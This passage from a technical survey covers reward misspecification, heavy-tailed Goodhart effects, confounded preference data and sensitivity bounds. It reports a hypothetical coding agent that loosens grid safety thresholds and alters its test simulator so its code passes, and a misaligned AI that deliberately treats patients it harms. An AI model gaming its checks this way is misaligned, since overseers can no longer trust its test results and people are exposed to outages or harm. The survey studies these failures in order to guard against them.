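Kwa and colleagues prove that the KL limit fails completely for heavy-tailed quantities. A quantity is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x eventually falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. Insurance losses and financial returns often behave roughly like this.

Suppose that under the base policy, the harm from an answer exceeds x with probability 1/x³ for any x above 1. Harms above 10,000 then occur once in a trillion answers. If a new policy causes them once in 1,000 answers and otherwise behaves as before, the average harm rises by about 15, but the KL divergence from the base policy is only 0.02 nats. A policy that instead causes harms above a million once in 100,000 answers also raises the average by about 15, with a KL divergence of 0.0003 nats. By moving further into the tail, a policy can cause any amount of extra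 harm with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. If the probability of exceeding x were e^(−x) instead, causing harms above 10,000 once in 1,000 answers would require a KL divergence of about 10 nats.

Kwa and colleagues apply this construction to the error in a reward. If the error is heavy-tailed and the true value is not, some policies get an arbitrarily high reward and stay arbitrarily close to the base policy, but deliver no more true value than the base policy does. They call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, although "catastrophic" here means only that the optimisation fails to increase true value. If the omitted component were itself a heavy-tailed harm, the same construction would allow an unlimited loss.

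These proofs show that bad policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think that a small KL penalty is more likely to produce a policy far from the base, whose true value may well be high. They are more worried about training that holds the KL divergence at a fixed target. Once the reward is large, a policy can raise it further without increasing its KL divergence by making its rare hacks more extreme and its ordinary answers worse.

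Light-tailed error helps, but it isn't sufficient. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, then the true value rises without limit as the developer relaxes the KL penalty. They doubt that independence holds in practice, and give an example where it fails. In the example, true values follow a standard normal distribution. The proxy is exact for very good and very bad answers, but it adds noise with a standard deviation of 2 to answers within one standard deviation of the average. The proxy is right on average at every level of quality, yet almost all of the highest scores go to middling answers with large positive noise. Selecting ever higher scores therefore can't raise the average true value above 1.

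They also tested two open reward models. The scores looked approximately normal for 16,000 texts that Llama 2 wrote, although one model's scores on random text were ambiguous. The text that their search found was so improbable that a policy using it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats, while gaining less than 0.03 in average reward. They could search only a tiny part of more than 10^2,000 possible texts, so they couldn't rule out a heavy tail.

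#### Later work on heavy tails

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also conclude that the result depends on the tail of the gap between goal and measure. They distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimisation doesn't help the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. The strong form is more likely when the gap has a long tail. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption that the gap is independent of the goal and adds a benign form.

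To fix this, Zhang and colleagues propose limiting a Rényi divergence of order above 1 instead of the KL divergence. They prove that the reward can then rise only by a finite amount, even for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards. The policy with the highest reward under an order-2 limit gives no probability to answers below some score and multiplies the probability of each other answer in proportion to how far its score exceeds that threshold. Because this policy has the highest measured gain for its χ², it also has the highest break-even share. Their analysis also shows that the gain from best-of-n is finite, because best-of-n makes no answer more than n times as likely as it was under the original policy.

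Their theorem limits the rise in the proxy, but the chi-squared limit on an omitted component also holds under heavy tails, as long as the component has a finite standard deviation. In the 1/x³ example, the first policy has a χ² of about a million, so the size of the change would be obvious. But the developer needs to know the standard deviation, and with a heavy tail, much of it may come from rare answers that a sample misses.

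#### Why nobody can check the tail

Testing the reward model doesn't show how heavy the omitted component's tail is. Light-tailed scores suggest that the errors within them are light-tailed too, but the scores needn't reflect a harm that the reward leaves out. Capping the reward doesn't help either, and can create an omission. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, a developer clips a stock-trading agent's rewards to a fixed range, so the agent has no reason to care how far a loss goes beyond that range.

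Even a developer who measured the component would learn little about its tail. If 10,000 base-policy answers led to no serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, at the 95% confidence level. Best-of-100 could raise that rate to 3%. The sample also wouldn't show how severe the unseen harms were.

The shape of the tail is therefore another sensitivity parameter that the developer has to assume. Occasionally the circumstances limit the tail. An agent that can't spend more than $500 of its user's money can't lose more than that, but the harm from bad medical advice has no comparable limit.

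### Naming the features that could matter

All these limits allow for any omitted component, including ones nobody would care about. A developer can tighten them by assuming the component depends only on certain features of an answer, such as its length, its tone or whether it gives medical advice.

Suppose that the component depends only on whether an answer gives medical advice, and that training raises the share of such answers from 10% to 20%. The relevant chi-squared divergence is then the one between these two shares, which is 0.1² ÷ (0.1 × 0.9), or about 0.11. The component can move by at most the square root of this, or about a third, of its standard deviation. This limit holds even if training changes the wording so much that the two policies have no answers in common and overlap fails, because both policies still give some answers with medical advice and some without.

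Liu and colleagues build a version of this assumption into their training method. They assume that the true objective is a weighted sum of known features, with unknown weights that are never negative, and they train the policy against the worst weights consistent with the proxy's correlation with the true objective. They first transform the features to be uncorrelated, each with a standard deviation of 1. If we ignore the requirement that weights are never negative, the divergence that matters is then the sum of the squared movements of the transformed features.

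Suppose that, for best-of-16, the proxy is one feature, which moves by 1.77, and two other features move by 0.5 and 0.3 (both figures invented). The restricted divergence is then 1.77² + 0.5² + 0.3², or about 3.5, instead of 7.26, and the break-even share rises from 43% to 90%. The developer can measure every number in this calculation by comparing the two policies' answers, though the weights remain unknown.

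The developer must, however, list everything that matters. A feature missing from the list gets a weight of zero, which repeats the original mistake. That mistake can be large. In one of Liu and colleagues' simulators, an agent sets pandemic policy, and the proxy omits political cost, which the true reward weights as heavily as infections. When they evaluated policies on features left out of training, performance dropped for the method that assumed a feature list, but very little for their general method. They also note that choosing suitable features for their glucose simulator would be difficult without knowing the clinicians' aims.

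### With no restriction on the objective

If a developer does not assume even a positive correlation between the proxy and the true objective, the chi-squared limit still applies, but the true change could be anything from −√χ² to +√χ² standard deviations. Changing the policy further extends both ends of this range equally.

In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2026) find the same symmetry in a model of delegation. A designer who doesn't know whether an AI shares their aims lets it decide which patients to treat. Treating a patient is worth +1 if it helps and −1 if it harms, and leaving a patient untreated is worth 0. The designer knows what proportion of a group the treatment would help and can fix how many of the group the AI treats.

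Suppose treatment has a payoff of 1 for the 60% of a group it helps and −1 for the 40% it harms. If the designer ignores the AI and treats everyone, the average payoff is 0.2. If the designer instead lets a perfectly informed AI choose which 60% to treat, an aligned AI achieves an average of 0.6. A misaligned AI would treat everyone whom treatment harms and only a third of those it helps, for an average of −0.2. The possible gain and the possible loss from using the AI are therefore both 0.4. Fixing the treatment rate at 80% halves both. Fudenberg and Liang prove that, with unrestricted information, each unit the designer adds to the best-case payoff lowers the worst-case payoff by one unit.

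Restricting what the AI knows can improve these terms. In a group that treatment will probably help, the best restriction lets the AI identify patients who would certainly be harmed but not those who would certainly benefit. A misaligned AI then does less damage because it can no longer withhold treatment only from patients who are sure to benefit. Suppose the AI's information can never put a patient's chance of benefit above 80%, and the designer has it treat 75% of the group. The best case is then 0.45 and the worst case 0.05. Compared with treating everyone, the designer risks losing 0.15 for a possible gain of 0.25. In a group that treatment will probably not help, the best restriction instead lets the AI identify patients who would certainly benefit but not those who would certainly be harmed.

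#### Conditions for catastrophe

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, study a much more capable agent. It knows how the world works and chooses whatever plan best achieves a fixed proxy that depends only on outcomes. No base policy restrains it. In one example, a coding agent runs the software for an electricity grid and is rewarded for reducing outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds, then alters the simulator so that the code still passes. This creates a serious risk of a catastrophic blackout.

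Marklund and colleagues compare two ways of acting in ignorance. An agent that behaves at random achieves little but also does little damage. An untrained robot, for example, falls over and stays there. An extremely capable agent that pursues an arbitrary goal may rearrange the world into something worthless. They call a result catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold set between those of these two outcomes.

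Their main theorem gives the minimum amount of information about people's preferences that a proxy must contain to keep such an agent above the threshold. This minimum is the product of two numbers. The first grows as the value of pursuing an arbitrary goal approaches zero. The second is one divided by the chance that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome if it tried. It is large because the designer can't know in advance which good outcomes will be achievable, so the proxy must rank a great many of them correctly.

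The size of the minimum depends on the values chosen. Suppose the safety threshold is 0.5 on a scale where the best outcome is worth 1, the arbitrary goal is worth 0.001 (including an allowance for its spread), and the chance of achieving a given outcome is one in a billion. The formula then gives a minimum of about 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte, which is an ordinary amount of data. Marklund and colleagues argue for far larger figures. They suggest that specifying one safe outcome might take terabytes and that the proxy might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

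The theorem also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one blackout is bad reveals nothing about the next. A second version lets the agent generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes but not between groups. Marklund and colleagues argue that the requirement would remain enormous, because similar outcomes tend to be achievable or unachievable together. People's values surely carry over between groups to some extent, but Marklund and colleagues leave other forms of generalisation to future work.

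A third theorem concerns a weaker agent, which a KL penalty keeps close to uninformed behaviour. Suppose the best uninformed policies are not all equally good in practice. Then for any amount of information, however small, there is a proxy that contains no more than that amount and does better than uninformed behaviour at some strength of optimisation. The theorem gives no method for finding that strength.

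## What if hidden influences entered through the preference data?

A reward model is estimated from records of human choices, which ordinary confounding can distort. If an unrecorded factor affects both which answers people see and how they rate them, the model's estimate of how much the answers' features matter will include that factor's influence. The measured gain may then be partly false, apart from any error caused by what the reward leaves out.

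### How a reward model credits the wrong feature

Suppose an assistant answers in either numbered steps or plain prose, and the format doesn't affect anyone's opinion of the answer. Users choose the format in an account setting, which the training records don't include. Half of the users are beginners, and 80% of them have chosen numbered steps (all numbers here are invented). The other half are experts, and 20% of them have chosen numbered steps. Beginners approve of 90% of the answers they get, and experts approve of 50%.

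Beginners received 80% of the numbered answers, so those answers have an approval rate of 82%, compared with 58% for prose. A reward model fitted to these clicks will score numbered answers higher, and training on it will turn every answer into a numbered list. The reward model's score will rise, but approval will stay at 70%.

The E-value suits this problem, though not a missing objective. The ratio of the two approval rates is 1.41, which has an E-value of 2.2. Beginners are four times as common among people who saw numbered steps and 1.8 times as likely to approve. By Ding and VanderWeele's formula, this difference in experience could create a ratio of up to 1.5, which is enough to explain the whole difference in approval.

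Testing the reward model on new clicks from the same users would not expose the mistake, because the new clicks would show the same 82% and 58%. The bounds based on the correlation r between the proxy and the true objective do allow for this mistake, since a wrongly credited feature lowers the true r just as a missing one does. But a developer who estimates r from confounded ratings will probably get too high a figure, which weakens the bounds.

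Pairwise comparisons correct for some annotators being more generous than others, because each annotator judges both answers, but they don't correct for differences in taste. Suppose experts write 90% of the coding questions in the data and prefer the terser of two answers 80% of the time, while beginners prefer it 20% of the time. Terse answers win 74% of the comparisons, which the standard model turns into a score advantage of 1.05. If a school then adopts the assistant and beginners ask 90% of the questions, terse answers should win only 26% of the time. The correct advantage is now −1.05, so the reward model favors terse answers as strongly as it should penalize them. Collecting more of the same data won't help if the questions don't reveal who wrote them.

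In causal terms, each person has a judgement that they would give of any answer, but the data contain only their judgements of answers they saw. Hess, Frauen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, list three standard assumptions for inferring the missing outcomes in such records. For preference data they amount to the following:

- **Consistency.** The recorded rating is the one the person would give if shown that answer. This fails if ratings depend on which other answers the person has just read.
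- **Overlap.** Every kind of person had some chance of seeing every kind of answer.
- **Unconfoundedness.** Among people with the same recorded characteristics, who saw which answer has nothing to do with how they would rate it.

A developer who pays annotators can satisfy the third assumption by randomly assigning them prompts and answers. But the annotators then judge answers to other people's prompts, and they may not want the same things as the people who wrote the prompts. With real users, the developer can randomise the answers but not the prompts.

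### Learning from copies and clicks

Most users never rate an answer, but companies can record whether they copy it, share it or skip it. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, fit a reward model to such records. They assume that a user copies an answer only if the user likes it and is inclined to act. A user who didn't copy an answer may therefore have liked it but had no reason to copy it.

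Let p be the probability that the user likes an answer and t the probability that the user is inclined to act. The chance that an uncopied answer was liked is then

p(1 − t) ÷ (1 − pt)

Suppose users like 80% of both factual and chatty answers, but t is 0.9 for the factual answers and 0.1 for the chatty ones. Users then copy 72% of the factual answers and 8% of the chatty ones. A reward model that treats every uncopied answer as disliked would strongly favour factual answers over chatty ones. By the formula, users liked 29% of the uncopied factual answers and 78% of the uncopied chatty ones.

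Wang and colleagues train two estimators, one for p and one for t, and use this formula and similar ones to divide the uncopied answers between "liked" and "disliked". They prove that the result is unbiased if the estimated divisions are correct. To test the method, they took three datasets with explicit ratings, simulated which answers users would have copied, and hid the rest of the ratings. Compared with treating uncopied answers as disliked, their method raised the share of variance in the true ratings that the reward model explained:

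| Dataset | Uncopied treated as disliked | Wang and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 12% | 31% |
| UltraFeedback | 15% | 52% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 55% | 79% |

The improvement also carried over to training. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the PKU-SafeRLHF reward scored 0.93 on HarmBench, a test of resistance to harmful requests, compared with 0.84 when trained with the simpler reward model.

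The method has two difficulties with real clicks. The first is that copying rates give only the product of p and t. A rate of 8% fits an answer that 80% of users like and 10% are inclined to copy, but it fits equally well an answer that 10% like and 80% are inclined to copy. The formulas treat the two probabilities symmetrically, so telling them apart requires information other than the clicks.

The second difficulty is confounding. The method assumes that, for a given prompt and answer, liking and acting are independent. Suppose that half of the users are in a hurry, and like 90% of answers and are inclined to act on 90%, while the other half like 50% and are inclined to act on 10%. Users then copy 43% of answers. Even a developer who knew the correct average of t, which is 0.5, would divide 43% by 0.5 and conclude that users like 86% of answers, when they actually like 70%. If some kinds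 of answer attract more hurried users than others, the reward model will overrate those kinds.

#### What a few careful labels can fix

Users also click by mistake or approve of answers that don't help them. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, allow for errors in both directions and let the error rates differ from answer to answer. Let m be the chance that somebody who truly prefers an answer fails to approve it, and f the chance that somebody who doesn't prefer it approves anyway. The true share of people who prefer the answer is then

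(approval rate − f) ÷ (1 − m − f)

This formula gives a break-even figure for the feedback itself. Suppose that 60% of users approve of candid answers and 70% approve of flattering ones. If m is 0.1 for both and nobody approves of a candid answer by mistake, the true share for candid answers is 0.6 ÷ 0.9, or 67%. If f is 0.3 for flattering answers, their true share is (0.7 − 0.3) ÷ (0.9 − 0.3), which is also 67%. So flattery's lead would disappear if 30% of the people a flattering answer didn't really serve approved of it anyway.

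Pan and colleagues note that m and f generally can't be determined from noisy feedback alone. They also use a small set of clean labels, which a company might get from expert audits or from asking several people about the same answer. Their method adjusts the error rates until the corrected feedback matches the clean labels across similar texts. This lets a company measure the error rates instead of assuming them, at least where the clean labels cover the relevant kinds of answer. But if an expert labels an answer straight away, even a clean label leaves out the answer's later effects.

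### Bounding the error on answers nobody labelled

A reward model learns from one collection of answers and then scores another, because training changes what the assistant writes. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026) study this situation for language models in general in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*. Given labelled texts from a source, such as comments on Reddit, and unlabelled texts from a target, such as comments on another site, they ask how large a model's average error is on the target.

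The usual estimate weights each source text by its probability in the target divided by its probability in the source. It also uses a second model to predict the error on the target texts. The combination is called doubly robust because it is correct if either the weights or the predictions are correct.

Both ingredients rely on a numerical summary of the text, which misses two kinds of information. Some is outside the text, such as who wrote or labelled it. Some is in the text but lost in the summary. Lin and colleagues bound the resulting bias by adapting Chernozhukov and colleagues' general bound for omitted variables:

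|bias| ≤ ρ × C_Y × C_D × σ × ν

| Term | What it measures | How researchers set it |
|---|---|---|
| σ² | Average squared mistake in predicting the model's error from the summary | Estimate from the source labels |
| ν² | Average squared weight, using only the summary | Estimate from both sets of texts |
| C_Y² | Share of σ² that the omitted variables would explain | Assume or benchmark |
| C_D² | Proportion by which the omitted variables would raise ν² | Assume or benchmark |
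| ρ | Correlation between the corrections that the omitted variables would make to the predictions and to the weights | Assume or benchmark, with 1 as the worst case |

Lin and colleagues benchmark the last three terms by comparing a crude summary with a richer one and treating the difference as if it were the omitted information. If some target labels are available, researchers can also raise the product ρ × C_Y × C_D until the bound reaches the error they observe.

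Lin and colleagues did this with GPT-4.1 and a set of competition mathematics problems that the model had probably seen in training. The targets were two altered versions, one with superficial changes and one with changes to the underlying logic. The usual estimate was too optimistic for both, and more so for the version with altered logic. The omitted variables also had to be much stronger to account for the observed performance on that version.

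The researchers repeated the analysis with several ways of summarising the problems. Weaker omitted variables could overturn the result with GPT-4.1's own summaries than with any of the others, largely because its summaries differed clearly between the original problems and those with altered logic. Most of the others gave a ν² close to 1, which means they showed almost no difference. One, based on a word list, gave a large negative ν². That estimate had failed, because an average of squares can't be negative. Lin and colleagues suggest that the two sets of problems may barely overlap when described by that list.

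They also trained models to minimise the worst-case error instead of the usual estimate. In one experiment, the models predicted how positive a sentence would seem to readers, after training on sentences that writers had meant positively and testing on ones meant negatively. Performance improved as the assumed product rose to about 0.8, then declined. For hate speech, with models trained on Reddit and tested on the site Gab, performance peaked when the assumed product was only about 0.06. A product that suits one shift in data can therefore be more than ten times too high for another, and excessive caution made the models worse.

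#### Applying the bound to a reward model

Lin and colleagues' bound translates directly to reward training, though they don't apply it there. The source is the base policy's answers, for which the developer collects new human labels. The target is the trained policy's answers, which have scores but no labels. The weight is the probability ratio L, and the error is how much an answer's score exceeds its label on a common scale.

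If the measured gain is 1.77 standard deviations and the weighted labels indicate that score inflation grew by 0.57, the estimated true gain is 1.2. With σ = 0.8 and ν² = 8.26 (the value of 1 + χ² for best-of-16), σ × ν is 2.30, so hidden factors could cancel the estimated gain only if ρ × C_Y × C_D reached 1.2 ÷ 2.30, or 0.52. In the worst case, where ρ is 1, they could do this by explaining 52% of the remaining variance in the error and raising the average squared weight by 52%.

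If the developer used best-of-16 and the summary included each answer's rank among possible answers to its prompt, C_D would be zero. The rank alone determines the weight, so no hidden factor could change the weight as long as the same people asked the same questions. Hidden factors are a risk when training shifts features that the summary misses, or when new users arrive, as in the school example.

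The calculation covers only the gap between scores and labels. If the labels leave out a later effect on the user, σ and C_Y leave it out too, and the developer needs a separate bound for it.

### Learning a policy from confounded logs

Some developers skip the reward model and learn a policy directly from records of which answer the assistant gave and how it turned out. These records may omit factors that influenced the choice of answer, just as doctors' records may omit their reasons for choosing a treatment. The marginal sensitivity model, which the statistician Zhiqiang Tan introduced in 2006, limits how much such hidden factors can change a patient's odds of treatment. It assumes that the ratio between the odds given the records alone and the odds given the hidden factors as well lies between 1/Γ and Γ. Rosenbaum's Γ instead limits the ratio of treatment odds between two matched people.

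To see how this leads to a break-even figure, suppose an assistant's logs contain equal numbers of detailed and brief answers. 70% of the people who saw a detailed answer approved, compared with 50% of those who saw a brief one. If Γ is 5/3, or about 1.67, each person's true chance of seeing a detailed answer could have been anywhere from 37.5% to 62.5%.

In the worst case, the people who disliked a detailed answer had a 37.5% chance of seeing one. Each of them then represents 2.67 people (1 ÷ 0.375) instead of 2, and the share who would dislike detailed answers rises from 30% to 40%. The people who disliked a brief answer had a 62.5% chance of seeing one, so each represents 1.6 people, and their share falls from 50% to 40%. Both styles then have 60% approval, so the break-even Γ is 1.67. With a Γ of 2, brief answers could be ahead by 62.5% to 55%.

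Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement*, use this kind of worst case to choose a policy. They search for the policy with the largest guaranteed improvement over a baseline, whatever effect the hidden factors have within the limit set by Γ. In the example, with brief answers as the baseline, such a method would switch to detailed answers if the developer assumed a Γ below 1.67 and otherwise keep the brief ones.

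Kallus and Zhou's main case study is hormone replacement therapy. Observational data had suggested that it reduced coronary heart disease by 40–50%. A randomised trial run alongside the observational study found a dangerous increase in the disease among women on the therapy, and the researchers stopped that part of the trial early. Prescriptions later fell by 80%. Kallus and Zhou learned treatment policies from partly simulated data based on the observational study and evaluated them on the trial. Policies that ignored hidden factors did harm, while their method could improve on the baseline. If Γ is at least as large as the true confounding, the method guarantees only that the new policy is no worse than the baseline, apart from sampling error.

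#### A sharper bound and a stroke trial

Hess and colleagues improve on this method with a formula for the exact worst case, which removes the need for a numerical search. Their bound is sharp, meaning that no tighter bound follows from the same assumptions. They compared the methods on simulated data with a known amount of confounding and gave both robust methods the correct Γ. The table shows each policy's average improvement over choosing treatments at random.

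| True Γ | Standard doubly robust method | Kallus and Zhou | Hess and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.30 | 1.21 | 1.12 |
| 4 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.66 |
| 16 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.30 |

The standard method works best when confounding is weak, because a robust policy then gives up some benefit to guard against a very small risk. The standard method achieves almost nothing when confounding is strong.

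Hess and colleagues also ran both robust methods on the International Stroke Trial, which randomly assigned stroke patients to aspirin, heparin, both or neither. The aim was to lengthen patients' survival. They made blood pressure a hidden factor by removing 60% of the untreated patients with above-average blood pressure and 60% of the aspirin patients with below-average blood pressure, then deleting the readings. Their own method found the best policy overall. Kallus and Zhou's method soon fell back to its baseline policy as the assumed Γ rose.

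The new method did best with Γ set to 24, but the confounding that Hess and colleagues had created was far weaker. If the four treatment groups were equal in size and blood pressure split each of them in half, the removals changed the odds of getting aspirin by a factor of at most about 1.9. The Γ that produces the best policy is therefore a poor guide to how much confounding the data contain.

The true value of Γ can't be read from the records either. In *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025), which uses the same model, policymakers choose it based on their prior beliefs. An AI developer is better placed than a hospital because, if the logs contain everything the assistant saw, the developer can calculate the probability of every answer it gave. In that case, no hidden factor can have influenced the choice of answer, and Γ is 1. Confounding returns if users pick between answers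 or models, if the logs omit settings or earlier messages, or if only certain users leave feedback.

### Measuring what a reward model pays for

After training a reward model, a developer can test directly whether it rewards features it shouldn't. In *RATE* (2024), Reber, Richardson and colleagues have a language model rewrite each answer to change a single attribute, such as its sentiment, and measure how the score changes. Comparing the average scores of flattering and neutral answers isn't enough, because flattering answers may also be longer or better written.

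The rewriter rarely changes only that attribute. It may also correct typos or tidy the layout, and the reward model may pay for those changes too. The remedy is to rewrite the answer twice:

1. Rewrite a flattering answer to make it neutral.
2. Rewrite the neutral version to make it flattering again.
3. Compare the scores of the two rewritten versions and ignore the original.

Suppose the original scores 2.0, the neutral version 1.8 and the second flattering version 2.5 (invented figures). Comparing the original with the neutral version suggests that flattery is worth 0.2. But the rewriter also improved the prose, which added 0.5 and hid most of the loss from removing the flattery. Both rewritten versions have the better prose, so comparing them gives 0.7 for flattery. The correction works if the rewriter's side effects are the same when it removes flattery as when it adds it, and if they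 add the same amount to the score whether or not the answer is flattering.

The developer can then work out how much of a measured gain came from flattery. If flattery adds 0.7 to an answer's score and training raises the share of flattering answers by 40 percentage points, flattery accounts for 0.28 of the rise in the average score. Someone still has to decide whether that 0.28 is an error, because the test only measures what the reward model rewards, not what it should reward. Correcting the model is also harder than diagnosing it, since a penalty on one feature, such as length, can shift the bias to another.

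A missing consideration is much harder to find this way. If an attribute is missing from the reward model, changing it leaves the score the same, so the estimated effect is zero. The estimate is also zero for attributes that don't matter, such as British or American spelling. A zero is evidence of an omission only if somebody has already thought of the attribute and believes it should count.

Rewriting can't test some considerations because they aren't attributes of the text. A rewriter can remove the flattery from an answer about a quarrel, but it can't vary whether the answer leads the user to make peace while keeping the wording the same. The reward model would have to give the same wording the same score whether or not the user made peace.

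## How can one judge whether an omission of that strength is plausible?

The break-even share of 43% for best-of-16 is reassuring only if whatever the reward leaves out accounts for less than 43% of the variance in what people care about. Researchers can help readers judge this by benchmarking, which means expressing the break-even strength as a multiple of a measured factor's strength. Many readers will doubt that a hidden factor exists if it would have to be three times as strong as the strongest measured one, but if half the strength of that factor would be enough, the measured benefit is in doubt.

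### Removing a component on purpose

A developer whose reward combines several known components can adapt this idea by leaving one out deliberately:

1. Remove one component, such as harmlessness, from the reward.
2. Retrain the policy on the reduced reward, or use the reduced reward to reselect answers if the assistant uses best-of-n.
3. Record how far the removed component's average moves from its level under the base policy.
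4. Calculate the omitted share, treating the full reward as the true objective, and compare it with the break-even share.
5. Restore the component and repeat the test with the next one.

Suppose that a reward is the sum of scores for correctness, clarity and harmlessness, which are normally distributed with equal standard deviations. Suppose also that, among the base policy's answers, these scores have the following invented correlations: 0.5 between correctness and clarity, −0.2 between correctness and harmlessness, and −0.3 between clarity and harmlessness. If the reward omits one component, best-of-16 selection on the sum of the other two shifts the omitted component's average by 1.77 standard deviations times its correlation with that sum.

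| Component removed | Movement of its average (SD) | Omitted share | Multiple of its strength that could cancel the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | +0.45 | 31% | 1.4 |
| Clarity | +0.28 | 33% | 1.3 |
| Harmlessness | −0.51 | 31% | 1.2 |

The last column shows how strong, in the worst case, a component with the same correlation with the reduced reward would have to be to raise the omitted share to 43%. Omitting any one of the three therefore couldn't cancel the gain, but omitting a slightly stronger one could.

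The omitted shares are almost equal, but the omitted scores move very differently. Correctness would improve even if the reward left it out, because clear answers tend to be correct. Harmlessness would fall by half a standard deviation if it were left out, but selection would still raise the sum of the other two scores by 3.06, so harmlessness would have to matter six times as much as it does to cancel the gain. The multiple of 1.2 is much lower because it allows for an omitted consideration that falls much further than harmlessness did.

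Reselecting only requires the developer to rescore existing answers. Retraining requires a full run for each component, but it also reveals side effects that selection doesn't produce. Like the rewriting test, both versions cover only considerations that somebody has already thought of, but they also require a way to score them. An answer's effect on the user a month later may be missing from the reward because it is hard to score, and it may behave quite differently from correctness or clarity.

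### When the benchmark is related to the omission

Economists who study how schooling affects wages worry about ability, which may raise both but is rarely in their data. They might use parents' education as a benchmark for how much ability matters. Diegert, Masten and Poirier (2026), in *Assessing Omitted Variable Bias when the Controls are Endogenous*, point out that ability and parents' education are probably related, and that many methods handle this badly. The most popular remedy, residualization, replaces ability with the part of it that parents' education can't predict. Their companion paper, *An Axiomatic Approach to Comparing Sensitivity Parameters* (2025), proves that residualization can lead to wrong conclusions about robustness.

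Suppose, for example, that a measured factor and a hidden one both have a standard deviation of 1, and that a one-unit increase in either raises the treatment by one unit. If their correlation is −0.5, a regression without the hidden factor gives the measured one a coefficient of 0.5. The part of the hidden factor that the measured one can't predict has a standard deviation of 0.87. On this scale the hidden factor looks 1.7 times as strong as the measured one, its benchmark, although their effects are equal.

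A researcher whose result could survive a ratio of up to 1.5 would wrongly conclude that no factor could overturn it unless that factor was stronger than the benchmark. With a correlation of +0.5, the ratio is 0.58, and the mistake is on the side of caution. The parts of a reward often trade off against each other, as harmlessness and clarity do in the earlier example, so developers need to watch for the mistake that makes a result look more robust than it is.

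Diegert and colleagues instead compare the full contributions. They divide the standard deviation of the hidden factors' combined contribution to the treatment by that of the measured factors' contribution. Let q be the share of the treatment's variance that the measured factors explain, and p the share of the outcome's remaining variance that the treatment explains. An effect keeps its sign as long as the ratio stays below

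√(p ÷ (p + q ÷ (1 − q)))

With q = 20% and p = 5%, hidden factors could overturn the result if they were 0.41 times as strong as the measured ones. With q = 50%, the threshold falls to 0.22 because the measured factors used for comparison are much stronger. The threshold is always below 1, so it would be a mistake to require hidden factors to be stronger than all the measured ones together.

Diegert and colleagues suggest comparing the threshold with the strength of each measured factor relative to all the others. They caution that these comparisons are only "reference points for speculation", since an omitted factor may be stronger than any measured one. They applied their method to a study of whether life on the American frontier made people more individualistic. The original researchers had used Oster's delta to argue that omitted factors didn't affect their conclusions. By the new measure,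 the findings on elections and property taxes held up, but those from questionnaires were often sensitive to omitted factors.

### False reassurance in simulations

In simulated data the hidden factor is known, so researchers can check whether a benchmark gives the right answer. Two 2026 bachelor's theses at Delft University of Technology did this. *Benchmarking the Unobserved* (Popdonchev, 2026) tested Cinelli and Hazlett's bound under the assumption that the hidden factor was no stronger than the strongest measured one. Each simulated study had 2,000 people, five equally strong measured factors, and a hidden factor unrelated to any of them.

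The bound contained the true bias in almost every run when the hidden factor was weak. Its success rate fell below 95% when the hidden factor was about 0.80 times as strong as a measured one, and below 50% at 0.94. The bound uses the measured factor as a benchmark for the hidden factor's maximum strength, but it became unreliable before the hidden factor reached that strength. A stronger hidden factor adds variation to both the treatment and the outcome, so each measured factor explains a smaller share of the total and the benchmark shrinks.

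As the bound began to fail, all the usual summary statistics, including the robustness value, moved in a direction that seemed more reassuring.

Popdonchev then made one measured factor much stronger than the rest. The hidden factor could then grow to 1.43 times the strength of the original measured factors before the success rate fell below 50%. The bound widened because the researcher had happened to measure something strong, not because the hidden factor had become less harmful. A reward with one dominant component, such as correctness, could make omissions look less threatening for the same reason.

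Vízner (2026), in *When the Propensity Model Is Wrong*, studied a benchmark for Γ, the limit on how far a hidden factor can shift the odds of treatment. The researcher fits a model that predicts who gets the treatment, removes one measured factor at a time, and takes the largest resulting change in anyone's odds as a plausible Γ. In the simulation, one factor had a U-shaped influence on treatment, but the fitted model allowed only linear effects. This error made every factor look less influential, including four whose influence was linear. The benchmark was therefore too low and the bounds too narrow, and the standard checks didn't reveal the problem. A developer estimating from logs which users choose which kind of answer could make the same mistake.

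Vízner suggests refitting the model in a more flexible form and repeating the benchmark. If the estimate rises, the original was probably too low. Popdonchev recommends that researchers either argue explicitly that their benchmark resembles the hidden factor or set the factor's strength from knowledge of the subject.

### Extending a small trial to all users

A developer could rely less on benchmarks by measuring the omitted component in a small randomised trial, for instance by following up volunteers for a month. But volunteers may benefit from the trained policy more than other users do. Asiaee, Pal and Huling (2026), in *Omitted-Variable Sensitivity Analysis for Generalizing Randomized Trials*, show that the resulting error has a simple form:

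effect on all users = adjusted trial effect + moderation strength × moderator imbalance

The adjusted trial effect accounts for the recorded differences between volunteers and other users. A moderator is a trait that changes how much a person benefits. Its strength is the change in benefit per unit of the trait, and its imbalance is the difference between the two groups' average traits after the same adjustment. The formula follows from assuming that a person's benefit changes linearly with the trait. If the benefit is a + b × trait and the groups' average traits differ by 0.4, their average benefits differ by 0.4 × b.

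Suppose the trained policy improves volunteers' later outcomes by an average of 0.30 points, and beginners make up 20% of volunteers but 60% of all users (invented figures). The average benefit to all users is zero if beginners benefit by 0.75 points less than experienced users (0.30 ÷ (0.60 − 0.20)). If the largest difference in benefit between recorded groups, such as younger and older users, is 0.2 points, the difference between beginners and experienced users would have to be almost four times as large to cancel the benefit.

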